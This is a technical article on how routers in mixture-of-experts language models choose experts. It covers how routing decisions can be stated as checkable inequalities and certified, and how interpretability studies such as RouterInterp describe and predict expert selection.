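# Specifying, describing and certifying the router in mixture-of-experts models

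## What the router does and why its behaviour is unverified

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small component (the router, or gating network) that selects a few experts for each piece of input. The design has become standard in large language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It appeals to developers because adding experts enlarges the model but hardly increases the computation per token, since each token still passes through only a few experts.

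The router is usually a single matrix, tiny compared with the experts, but it determines which experts process each token. Its choices emerge from training, and no developer writes down what they should be, so there is no specification to check them against.

### One layer, step by step

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer applies attention, which passes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector (its hidden state) separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, $E$ feed-forward networks replace the single one, and the router sits in front of them. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the equations for the version that covers most recent models.

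The router takes the hidden state $h$, after a normalisation step, and multiplies it by a matrix $P$ that has one row per expert:

$$g = P h$$

Each entry of $g$ is a logit, the raw score of one expert. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits and ignores the rest. The resulting set, $S$, is the token's route at that layer. A further function converts logits into weights $s_e$. Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the weights of all the experts add up to one. Sigmoid squeezes each logit separately into the range between 0 and 1, and the model then rescales the results. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

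$$\text{output} = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h)$$

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, selects two of them, and works with hidden states of only two numbers. Let the rows of $P$ be (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (0.5, 0.8) for C and (−1, 0.5) for D. The hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits 2, 1, 1.8 and −1.5, so the route is {A, C}. Softmax over all four gives A a weight of 0.45 and C a weight of 0.37. B and D never run. (The two weights add up to 0.82. Some models rescale them to one. The default settings for the Qwen2-MoE architecture in EasyDeL, an open-source model library, leave them alone.)

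If the hidden state moves to (1.4, 1.6), the logits become 1.4, 1.6, 1.98 and −0.6, and B replaces A in the route. A change of route like this is called a flip. The weights change smoothly as the hidden state moves, but an expert enters or leaves the route all at once.

Many models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the logits. To keep the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, most developers add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use during training. Others instead add a bias to each expert's score before top-k selection. The training procedure raises this bias for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones.

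### How many routes there are

Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model card from Qwen, the team that built it, gives 14.3 billion parameters in total, of which 2.7 billion are active for any one token. It has 24 layers, and zeromodels' *qwen1.5-moe-a2.7b*, a port of the model to the Keras software library, lists 60 "fine-grained" (small and numerous) experts besides the shared ones. With top-4 selection, the number of possible routes for one token at one layer is

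$$\binom{60}{4} = \frac{60 \times 59 \times 58 \times 57}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 487{,}635.$$

A single token has roughly $3 \times 10^{136}$ possible routes through all 24 layers. This is an upper bound, since some routes may never occur on real text, but it is far too many to check the router one route at a time.

In EasyDeL's defaults, the shared expert in this architecture has an inner width of 5,632, four times the 1,408 of an ordinary expert. At those sizes, half of the expert width used for any token does not depend on the route, so a result about the route covers only the other half.

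Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, shows the scale of a current large model. Mistral AI's documentation page for the preview of 6 October 2026, *Mistral Large 4*, lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. A German-language news report from news.at, also titled *Mistral Large 4*, cites the later model card for an active count of about 52 billion and describes 128 experts, of which four work at each step alongside one shared expert. The earlier Mixtral design had eight experts with top-2 selection, according to Qwen's announcement of its own model.

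| Model | Experts to choose from | Selected per token | Possible routes per token per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 487,635 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 128 | 4 | 10,668,000 |

Outsiders could use Mistral Large 4 from 6 October, but only through Mistral's own interface, which did not give them the matrix $P$. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the company released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training. Any finding about the preview's routes would need repeating on the released version.

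### Why there is no intended route

Training adjusts the numbers in $P$ as it does every other parameter. It computes a loss, calculates how a slight change to each number would alter that loss, and moves each number in the direction that lowers it.

The main loss is the task loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It affects the router only through the weights $s_e$ in the sum above. If A's contribution helped the prediction, training tends to raise A's weight for similar hidden states. B's output was not in the sum, so this training step gives no information about whether B would have done better.

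The balancing loss is even less specific. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified form of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bal}(P) = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(P h_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The formula averages each expert's weight over the tokens, compares the average with an equal share, and adds up the squared differences. With 60 experts, each should average one sixtieth. A router can reach that average by sending source code to one expert and legal prose to another, or by dividing tokens by some pattern no human reader would recognise, and the loss is the same in both cases.

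Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with small logits, that a router near the minimum of the balancing loss ignores any direction that all hidden states share. The shared part adds the same amount to every logit, which changes neither the softmax weights nor the top-k selection. They measured this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, an open model trained with a balancing loss, and found no sign of it in Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without one. The two models also had different optimisers (the algorithms that update the parameters), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Where the suppression occurs, it does not determine which token should go to which expert.

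Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that experts lose their specialisation when developers apply the balancing loss over small batches of text rather than large ones. Wang and colleagues try to explain this observation. At least in the small Qwen model, the starting point doesn't assign roles to experts either, because Qwen "upcycled" it from Qwen-1.8B, a dense model with no experts or router.

A network's behaviour can be unverified because nobody has defined what correct behaviour would be, and not only because nobody has checked it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, cites Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a program for computing factorials was correct. Turing could prove this property, which computer scientists call functional correctness, because mathematics defines the factorial. Nobody can define recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi in the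 same way, so Albarghouthi considers functional correctness an unrealistic goal for networks that do such tasks.

The router is harder to test than the cat recogniser. People can build a test set for the recogniser by agreeing on which pictures show a cat, but nobody can look at a token and say that expert 17 was the right one. One could define the right route as the one with the lowest task loss, but finding it for a single token at a single layer of the small Qwen model would take 487,635 trial runs with every other layer held fixed. It would also require the correct next token, which is available in training text but not in a user's unfinished prompt.

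The remaining option is to check single properties. Albarghouthi argues that someone who cannot say everything a neural network should do can often still state something it should or should not do. The most studied such property is robustness, meaning that small changes to the input should not change the output. The natural counterpart for a router is that small changes to the input should not change the route. This can be written down exactly because a route is determined by inequalities between logits. The requirement is modest, since a router could meet it while sending every token to the least useful experts in the layer.

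### The vocabulary of checking

A perturbation set is the stated collection of changed inputs over which a property must hold. In the toy layer, one such set is the square of side 1.2 containing all hidden states whose two numbers each lie within 0.6 of the corresponding number in (2, 1). The property to check is that the route stays {A, C} everywhere in the square.

Testing means running the system on particular inputs and checking the results. Here the property is false, because B displaces A at the point (1.4, 1.6), which lies in one corner of the square. But the route flips in only about 1.4 per cent of the square's area, so a test of ten random points will find no flip about 87 per cent of the time. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the corresponding region may be far harder to hit.

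Verification means reasoning about every member of the perturbation set. If we shrink the square so that each number stays within 0.1 of its original value, A's logit stays between 1.9 and 2.1, C's stays between 1.67 and 1.93, B's never exceeds 1.1, and D's never exceeds −1.35. Neither B nor D can therefore overtake A or C at any of the infinitely many points in the square. This calculation is a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds over the whole perturbation set. Some certificates are weaker and come with a stated failure probability. For example, a method that draws random samples might be wrong at most once in a thousand uses.

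A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, or does so no more often than its stated failure probability. A program that issued a certificate after ten passed tests would be unsound, as the larger square shows. Computing a range for each logit is sound, but it can fail to prove things that are true. If each number in the hidden state can vary by 0.4, C's logit can fall to 1.28 and B's can rise to 1.4. The ranges overlap, so the method gives no certificate, even though no flip is possible. B's logit reaches 1.4 only when the second number of the hidden state is high, and C's falls to 1.28 only when that number is low, so the two can't happen together. Subtracting one logit from the other before looking for the worst case proves this, because it shows that C stays ahead of B by at least 0.52 and A stays ahead of B by at least 0.2.

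Albarghouthi similarly divides the field into complete and approximate verification. Complete verification turns the network and the property into a system of constraints and solves it, which either proves or disproves the property. Approximate verification passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, much as the ranges above do. A missing certificate in a report on a router is therefore not evidence of a flip, because the method may have been too coarse to rule one out.

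The certificate above covers changes to hidden states, whereas a user changes the words of a prompt. A perturbation set for a language model might contain every version of a prompt with one word swapped for a listed synonym. Any proof about routes over that set has to track the effect of the swap through all the earlier layers, each with its own router. A certificate also holds only for the weights and computing conditions used to produce it, and those conditions can include the other requests in the same batch.

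### Specifying, describing and certifying

The claim that someone has "checked" a router can answer any of three separate questions.

Specifying what the router should do means writing a property precisely enough that a calculation could decide whether it holds. "Similar tokens should go to similar experts" is too vague until someone defines "similar" for both tokens and experts. A property that is precise enough is "The route at layer 5 stays the same under every synonym swap on this list", whether or not it is true or practical to prove.

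A description of the router summarises its observed behaviour, such as that a certain expert receives mostly punctuation. It can be useful and accurate on most tokens, but the router does not have to follow it. Descriptions may also cover only part of the router's behaviour, since Wang and colleagues conclude that the patterns of expert use in trained models are often hard for people to interpret.

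Certifying the router requires a specified property, a perturbation set, and a sound argument that covers the whole set. It does not require a description of the router. For example, the proof that the toy route stays {A, C} does not depend on what A and C are for, and it gives no reason to think they were good choices.

These claims need different evidence. If a developer reports that expert 12 handles chemistry, the reader needs to know what share of chemistry tokens reach expert 12 and what share of the tokens that reach it concern chemistry. If the developer reports that a route cannot change, the reader instead needs the perturbation set and the proof.

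## Stating a routing decision as a property that can be checked

The router selects experts 1 and 3 for a token exactly when each of them has a higher logit than every other expert. For a linear router, each of these pairwise comparisons is a linear inequality on the hidden state.

### A route as a list of inequalities

Write $w_i$ for the row of the router's matrix that belongs to expert $i$. The expert's logit is then $w_i \cdot h$, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Leaving ties aside, the router selects the set $S$ exactly when

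$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot h > 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in S \text{ and every } j \notin S.$$

If all these inequalities hold, only the other $k-1$ members of $S$ can outrank a given member, so every member is in the top $k$. If one inequality fails, some expert outside $S$ scores at least as high as one inside it, and $S$ is not the top $k$. Pairing each of the $k$ selected experts with each of the $E-k$ unselected ones gives $k(E-k)$ inequalities. For top-4 selection from 60 experts, that is 4 × 56 = 224 inequalities per token per layer, and for top-4 from 128 it is 496.

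*Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same inequalities from a different starting point. It defines the selected route $S$ as the set of $k$ experts with the largest sum of logits. With 60 experts and $k=4$, checking this directly means comparing $S$ with 487,634 other sets. Only the 224 comparisons with sets that differ from $S$ in one expert are necessary. If a set differs in two experts, adding two of those single-swap inequalities shows that its sum is smaller, and the same argument covers sets that differ in three or four.

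Softmax and sigmoid preserve the order of the logits, so ranking the experts before or after applying them gives the same result. Adding a load-balancing bias to the logits only adds a constant, $b_i - b_j$, to each inequality. But if a model adds the bias after a sigmoid, the comparison is no longer linear in $h$, and the set of hidden states that share a route can have curved edges.

The running example from here on is a router with four experts, top-2 selection and hidden states of two numbers, $(x, y)$. Its rows are $w_1 = (2, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 2)$, $w_3 = (0.6, 1.6)$ and $w_4 = (-1, 0)$. At the hidden state $h = (1.0, 0.8)$ the logits are 2.0, 1.6, 1.88 and −1.0, so the route is {1, 3}. Two selected and two unselected experts give four inequalities:

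| Selected over unselected | Inequality | Left side at $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | $2x - 2y > 0$ | 0.40 |
| 1 over 4 | $3x > 0$ | 3.00 |
| 3 over 2 | $0.6x - 0.4y > 0$ | 0.28 |
| 3 over 4 | $1.6x + 1.6y > 0$ | 2.88 |

The smallest left side, 0.28, is the routing margin, the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one.

Each inequality holds on one side of a straight line, or of a flat surface when the hidden state has more than two dimensions. The hidden states that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron. In the running example, the first and last inequalities together require $y$ to lie between $-x$ and $x$, which is the quarter of the plane to the right of the two diagonals. The other two inequalities hold automatically there, so half of the full list of $k(E-k)$ inequalities is redundant in this case, although Su and colleagues call the list minimal. The inequality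 with the smallest gap at $h$, expert 3 over expert 2, is one of the redundant ones. If the hidden state moves upwards out of the region, expert 2 displaces expert 1 and expert 3 stays. The routing margin therefore does not identify the nearest flip, and finding the distance to it takes a separate calculation.

In the remaining three quarters of the plane, the router selects {2, 3} at the top, {2, 4} on the left and {1, 4} at the bottom. Top-2 selection from four experts has six possible routes, but this router can select {1, 2} or {3, 4} only at hidden states where scores tie.

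A polyhedron is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. So if the route is {1, 3} at all four corners of a square, it is {1, 3} throughout the square. A box in thousands of dimensions has too many corners to check, but each inequality reaches its worst value when every coordinate takes its worst value for that inequality. Checking the whole box therefore takes 224 short calculations, one for each inequality.

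A routing specification has to account for ties, where experts receive equal router scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines each route's region with strict inequalities and treats the boundaries separately. The boundaries have zero volume, but the layer's output jumps there. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) instead breaks ties by ranking the experts in a fixed order of priority, so some of the inequalities become "greater than or equal to" and every hidden state belongs to exactly one route. A specification with strict inequalities needs no tie rule, but it rejects any perturbation set that touches a boundary.

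### Five kinds of property

Albarghouthi writes specifications in three parts. A precondition states which inputs count, a middle part runs the network, and a postcondition states what must be true of the result. An input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. His properties concern a network's inputs and outputs and leave its internals alone, so to use the form here one has to treat the router as the program and the route as its output. With $B$ for the perturbation set and $S(h')$ for the route at $h'$, the requirement that the route stay {1, 3} becomes

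$$\{\, h' \in B \,\} \quad r \leftarrow S(h') \quad \{\, r = \{1,3\} \,\}$$

Changing the postcondition gives other properties. Let $B$ be the square centred on $h$ where $x$ runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and $y$ from 0.5 to 1.1.

| Property | Condition at every $h'$ in $B$ | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stability | $S(h') = S(h)$ | False: the route is {2, 3} at (0.7, 1.1) |
| Containment in a pool $A$ | $S(h') \subseteq A$ | True for the pool {1, 2, 3} |
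| Expert $j$ is never selected | $j \notin S(h')$ | True for expert 4 |
| Expert $i$ is always selected | $i \in S(h')$ | True for expert 3, false for expert 1 |
| The answer stays the same | $\text{answer}(h') = \text{answer}(h)$ | The router alone does not settle it |

Exact stability is the strictest requirement on the route. Where it holds, the selected experts stay the same and the layer is an ordinary feed-forward network made of those experts with smoothly varying weights, so verification methods developed for networks without routers can be applied to it. The drawback is that even a trivial change in the selection counts as a failure. If experts 1 and 2 computed nearly the same function, the swap at (0.7, 1.1) would hardly affect the output, but it would still violate the property.

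A variant of exact stability compares two versions of a router, for example before and after extra training. For image classifiers, Albarghouthi suggests requiring two networks to agree only near a finite set of chosen images, because they are very unlikely to agree on every possible image and most possible images are meaningless noise. For a router, one could choose a set of prompts and require both versions to select the same routes at hidden states close to the ones those prompts produce.

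Containment permits flips as long as every selected expert comes from the pool. With a pool of eight experts and top-4 selection, 70 of the 487,635 routes remain possible. Containment is useful for limiting which experts need examining, and random sampling can certify it. It doesn't specify which experts in the pool run, or with what weights. With a pool of exactly $k$ experts, containment is the same as exact stability, while with a pool of all 60 it always holds and so is uninformative.

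The weakest useful form of containment excludes a single expert $j$, so the pool contains every other expert. An auditor can use it to keep an expert they believe to be faulty away from certain inputs. The router never selects $j$ on $B$ if at least $k$ other experts outscore it at every point of $B$, and these can be different experts at different points. In the example, experts 1 and 3 outscore expert 4 throughout the square. The property does not cover other experts that may have the same fault.

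Someone who relies on an expert's contribution, say because the model needs it to refuse dangerous requests, wants the opposite property, that the router always selects it. Exact stability guarantees this for every expert on the original route, but containment in a larger pool does not. Even an expert that is always selected may receive little weight. The router selects expert 3 everywhere in the square, but if the weights of the two selected experts are rescaled to add up to one, expert 3's weight falls from 0.47 at $h$ to 0.27 at the corner (1.3, 0.5). A specification can also require a minimum weight.

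Checking corners is no longer safe once the route may change. The region in which the router selects a given expert is the union of the regions of all routes that include it, and with top-4 of 60 there are up to 32,509 such routes. Su and colleagues describe this union as non-convex. In the running example the unions are convex (expert 1's is the half-plane below the diagonal $y = x$), but a router with three experts, top-2 selection and the rows (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives a non-convex one. It selects expert 1 at (1, 2) and at (1, −2), but not at (1, 0), halfway between them, where the logits are 0, 1 and 1. A method that checked only the two endpoints would wrongly certify that the router selects expert 1 everywhere between them. Containment and exclusion also involve unions of regions and have the same problem.

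The last property in the table places no condition on the route, so a model can satisfy it while running experts that nobody has examined. It matters most to users, but it requires a definition of "the answer", such as the next token with the highest score, and a proof has to cover the whole model. Exact stability does not imply it, because even with the route fixed, the experts' outputs vary with the hidden state, and the answer can vary with them. When the route does change, the size of the jump in the layer's output depends on the experts involved. For example, experts 1 and 2 tie at (0.9, 0.9), where each would receive a rescaled weight of 0.46, so the layer's output jumps by 0.46 times the difference between their outputs.

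### When the condition is about meaning

Developers and users are more likely to make another kind of claim, such as "medical text goes to expert 7". The conclusion is easy to write as $7 \in S(h)$, although the claim must also specify the layer and whether every token of a medical text, including "the" and the commas, must reach expert 7 or only some share of them. The precondition is hard to formalize because no list of inequalities on words or hidden states defines medical text.

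Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way around this. Their example is a network that steers a car and has to slow down when a stop sign appears. Nobody can describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a second network to recognise stop signs and use its output in the specification. They call it a specification network. The property becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must decelerate". For a router, with $m$ as a network that recognises medical text, it would be

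$$\{\, \text{true} \,\} \quad r \leftarrow S(h), \;\; c \leftarrow m(h) \quad \{\, c = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; 7 \in r \,\}$$

Xie and colleagues check such a property by complete verification. Their constraints are an equation for every neuron in both networks and the negation of the property, so any solution is a counterexample.

The proof covers only the hidden states that the specification network recognises. Suppose that in the running example this network is a classifier that labels a hidden state "medical" when $x$ exceeds 1.15. Within the square, $y$ never exceeds 1.1, so $x$ is larger than $y$ for every state labelled medical, and the router selects expert 1. The property "medical text goes to expert 1" is therefore proved over the square. Now suppose that a real medical sentence produces the hidden state (0.8, 1.0). The classifier doesn't label it medical, and the router sends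 it to experts 2 and 3. The proof is still valid, but it is false that all medical text goes to expert 1. If the classifier never labelled anything medical, the property would hold for any router. Judging such a proof therefore requires knowing how often the specification network recognises real examples.

Errors in the other direction produce false alarms. If the specification network labels a cake recipe as medical and the router sends it elsewhere, the solver reports a counterexample even though the routing may be correct.

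Xie and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. One of their properties was that whenever a network trained to detect a certain class fires, the main classifier must name that class. For ten types of German traffic sign, the solver proved this for every pair of networks they trained. For handwritten digits, it ran out of time once and otherwise found counterexamples. They suspect the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The sign detectors had only 15 hidden neurons each, and the proofs show that two very small networks agree, not that they recognize signs correctly. Xie and colleagues were not trying to show that the method scales, and nothing in the experiment suggests it would work on a complete language model.

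When they asked for counterexamples among all possible digit images, the solver often returned random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical images, and counted only inputs it could reproduce closely. The counterexamples began to look like digits. A solver that searches all hidden states may similarly find a flip at a vector that no prompt ever produces. Restricting the search with a second network makes the counterexamples more relevant, but it also makes the proof depend on what that network has learned to reproduce.

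Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to reduce the risk that both networks share a mistake. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. Different developers' claims about "medical text" could then at least refer to the same thing. Before attempting a proof, it makes sense to observe whether expert 7 tends to receive medical text.

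### Auditing experts one at a time

If an auditor could trust the router to send each expert only a certain kind of input, the auditor could examine the experts separately. This would help because each expert is much smaller than the whole model. But even one expert is large for a verifier. An ordinary expert in the small Qwen model has an inner width of 1,408, while the largest network in Xie and colleagues' experiments had 105 hidden neurons.

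The argument needs two guarantees. One is about the expert and requires that its output have some desired property $C$ for every hidden state in a region $D$. The other is about the router and requires that it select the expert only when the hidden state lies in $D$:

$$\{\, h \in D \,\} \quad y \leftarrow \mathrm{FFN}_i(h) \quad \{\, y \in C \,\}$$

$$\{\, h \in B \,\} \quad r \leftarrow S(h) \quad \{\, i \in r \;\rightarrow\; h \in D \,\}$$

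Together they imply that whenever expert $i$ runs on a hidden state in $B$, its output has the property $C$.

Without the guarantee about the router, an audit of an expert can miss inputs that the expert receives. Suppose an auditor checks expert 1 of the running example on all hidden states with a positive $x$. At (−1, −2) the logits are −2, −4, −3.8 and 1, so the router selects experts 4 and 1, and expert 1 runs on an input outside the audited region. Similarly, an auditor who checks expert 7 only on medical text needs a guarantee that only medical text goes to expert 7. A proof of the converse, "Medical text goes to expert 7", would not be enough, because expert 7 might also receive poetry.

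The guarantee is easier to obtain with top-1 selection, because each expert's region is a single polyhedron with at most $E-1$ sides. The auditor can get this region directly from the router's matrix and use it as $D$. With larger $k$, the region is a union of many polyhedra. The auditor could instead check the expert on all of $B$, which would require no guarantee about the router but would not make use of the expert's specialisation.

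What an expert represents does not reliably show which inputs the router sends it. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained toy models to compress and reconstruct lists of artificial features, with one expert active per input. In one experiment, 387 of 1,000 experts represented exactly one feature cleanly. When only that feature was present, the router chose the expert 67 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 100 per cent when the researchers set the router's starting weights to assign features to experts. They conclude that it is misleading to treat a mixture-of-experts model as an aggregation of dense models, because the router limits what each expert learns from. Their models are far simpler than a language model, but the result is a reason to check the router directly instead of inferring its behaviour from the experts.

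*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has a theorem structured like the argument for separate audits. It covers top-1 routing where linear scores can separate the regions and each region has a strong specialist. The theorem bounds the model's error by the specialists' errors on their own regions, plus the error added by learning the routing rule and by using experts that are still being trained. The bound is on average error, so it does not rule out a bad result on a particular input, which a safety audit would have to do.

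Even together, the two guarantees don't ensure that the model's output has the audited property. When more than one expert is selected, the layer adds their weighted outputs, and a property of each output may not hold for the sum. Suppose that every expert's output is a single number and that the audit has ruled out values between −0.5 and 0.5. At $h$, expert 1 has a rescaled weight of 0.53 and expert 3 has 0.47. If expert 1 outputs 1 and expert 3 outputs −1, both pass the audit, but the mixture is 0.06, which is inside the forbidden range. Convex properties do hold for the mixture when the weights add up to one. For example, if no expert's output is longer than some limit, the mixture isn't either. An auditor can therefore choose convex properties, though these may not be the ones of interest. Any shared expert also contributes to the sum and needs its own audit.

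The mixture is also only an intermediate vector that later layers read, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether the model will go on to give dangerous advice. According to Albarghouthi, Turing's 1949 proof was built by establishing one lemma for each instruction of the program and then joining the lemmas. A proof about a language model's answer could have the same form, with each layer's guarantee serving as the next layer's assumption. Audits of the experts would supply some of the lemmas. The attention layers would need their own lemmas because they carry one token's result into the hidden states of others. Every later router would also need its own because its inputs depend on which experts ran before it.

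## Describing what each expert is selected for

A description in words can replace a list of inequalities only if a reader can use it to work out whether the router will select the expert for a given token. "Medical text goes to expert 7" looks like such a description. Whether sentences like this can be accurate depends on how trained routers divide up tokens, which researchers disagree about.

### Subjects, tasks or unrelated features

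In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue for the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, in which each expert handles a collection of narrow and unrelated categories. They contrast it with what they call the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, in which each expert handles a subject area, such as medicine or mathematics, as the word "expert" suggests. Text contains far more narrow categories than a layer has experts, so under either hypothesis each expert must handle several. The hypotheses differ on whether the categories that share an expert are similar, like anatomy and surgery, or unrelated, like anatomy and spreadsheet formulas.

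They give two reasons to expect an expert to be selected for unrelated categories. First, an expert can use the same neurons for two purposes with little interference if the two rarely come up together, and related categories often do. Second, a small training batch covers few subjects, so the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason looks weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the two open models they study, because its batches held four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects.

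They also tested the subject view. They ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a public text collection whose parts include ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. Most of the ratios were close to 1, although some experts had much higher ratios for GitHub or ArXiv text. If experts specialised in these parts, most of the ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts could still specialise in subjects that cut across the Pile's parts.

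*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) gives similar evidence from three other comparisons, in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Much the same group of experts reappeared in every domain. Jaccard similarity, the number of experts two groups share divided by the number that appear in either, was about 0.87 overall in each model, and the lowest single value was 0.53.

Experts still show some preference for particular domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts the neurons that respond to only one domain, then compares each domain's share of these neurons within an expert to its share overall. In every domain and layer examined, some experts had more than the expected share. But an expert with one and a half times the usual proportion of medical neurons could still do mostly other things, so the result is compatible with mixed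 experts.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose a third account, in which experts carry out narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They base each description on the passages where the expert's output is largest, because the router may select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. This is a sensible way to learn what an expert does, but a specification of the router has to cover every token sent to the expert, including those where the expert contributes little.

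### How RouterInterp produces an explanation

To find units smaller than subjects, Lasy and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, the number $z_f$ measures how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, and roughly 64 or 128 of them are active for a token, depending on the version. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as words for bruises.

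If a linear router reads $h$, each feature adds $z_f\,(w_i \cdot d_f)$ to the logit of expert $i$. Nothing in this sum requires the features that favour an expert to be related. A row $w_i$ that points partly along a "bruise" direction and partly along a "diode" direction gives expert $i$ a higher logit in both cases. (In the real models the features come from the hidden state before the layer's attention step, so they leave out what attention adds before the router reads it.)

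Lasy and colleagues then look for the features that matter most to each expert. They define a margin $M_i$ for the expert, which is its logit minus the $k$-th highest logit among all the others. Ties aside, this is positive exactly when the router selects the expert. The estimated contribution of a feature is

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla M_i,$$

where the gradient $\nabla M_i$ gives the rate at which the margin changes as the hidden state moves in each direction.

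In the running example, expert 3 has a margin of $0.6x - 0.4y = 0.28$ at (1.0, 0.8). Suppose one feature points along the $x$-axis with strength 1.0 and another along the $y$-axis with strength 0.8. They contribute 0.60 and −0.32 to the margin. If the $x$ feature is removed, the router still selects expert 3, even though subtracting that feature's contribution leaves a margin of −0.32. The hidden state becomes (0, 0.8) and the logits become 0, 1.6, 1.28 and 0, so expert 1 drops out instead. Lasy and colleagues note that their score ignores such changes of competitor. It can shortlist features, but it doesn't prove that a feature causes a route.

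For each feature, they average the positive contributions over tokens where the router selects the expert and subtract the average over tokens where it does not. This discounts features that favour the expert everywhere. They assign each feature to at most one expert and keep the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert. More features would help a little, but the descriptions are already long. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to a description and raised its score by only about 0.03.

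The last step is to describe the features in words. For each feature on an expert's list, the researchers collect passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the router doesn't select the expert. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both kinds and writes a single description, merging overlapping patterns and keeping unrelated ones separate. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which they picked at random, the description covers words for bruises and other injuries, technical writing such as code and legal citations, the final fragments of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

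To see whether expert 2 is typical, they took each expert's 20 best features and grouped all the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If experts had subjects, they argue, an expert's features would all fall in one cluster. If the features were a random draw, they would fall in about 16.6 clusters, since

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

At the deepest layer tested in each model, the averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than a random collection, but much closer to random than to a single cluster.

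This is good evidence against a strict version of the subject view. A looser version could still be true, because a broad subject such as medicine might cover several of the 50 clusters. The random figure of 16.6 is also correct only if the clusters are equal in size. It would be lower for unequal clusters, so the experts may be less coherent than the comparison suggests.

### How well the explanations predict routes

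The F1 score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, recall is the share of real positives that the predictions find, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Lasy and colleagues first measured how well the features predict routes without verbal descriptions. They trained a simple classifier for each expert on the active features of about a million tokens. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers' F1 was 0.73, against 0.30 for a method that uses only the current token's identity. Across the five layers tested, F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.79, and at layer 4 the features barely beat a method that uses the current and previous tokens (0.57 against 0.54). Using only the strongest feature for each token cut the layer 12 score to 0.19, which suggests that routes depend on many features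 at once.

The explanation score measures how well the router's choices can be predicted from an expert's description alone. For each expert, the researchers assemble 100 short passages that the model that wrote the description hasn't seen. In 15 of them, the router selects the expert for at least one token, and the researchers highlight those tokens. In the other 85, the router never selects the expert, and they highlight random tokens. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the description and rates from 0 to 4 how well the highlighted tokens match it in context. A rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the router selects the expert. The explanation score is the F1 of these predictions.

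| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Descriptions by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp had the best average score on both models. Its headline improvement of about 65 per cent on gpt-oss-20b is relative to the token lists. Lasy and colleagues also had a language model write descriptions from ordinary passages that reach the expert, without sorting them by feature, and these scored 0.42. Using the features improved on that score by about 18 per cent.

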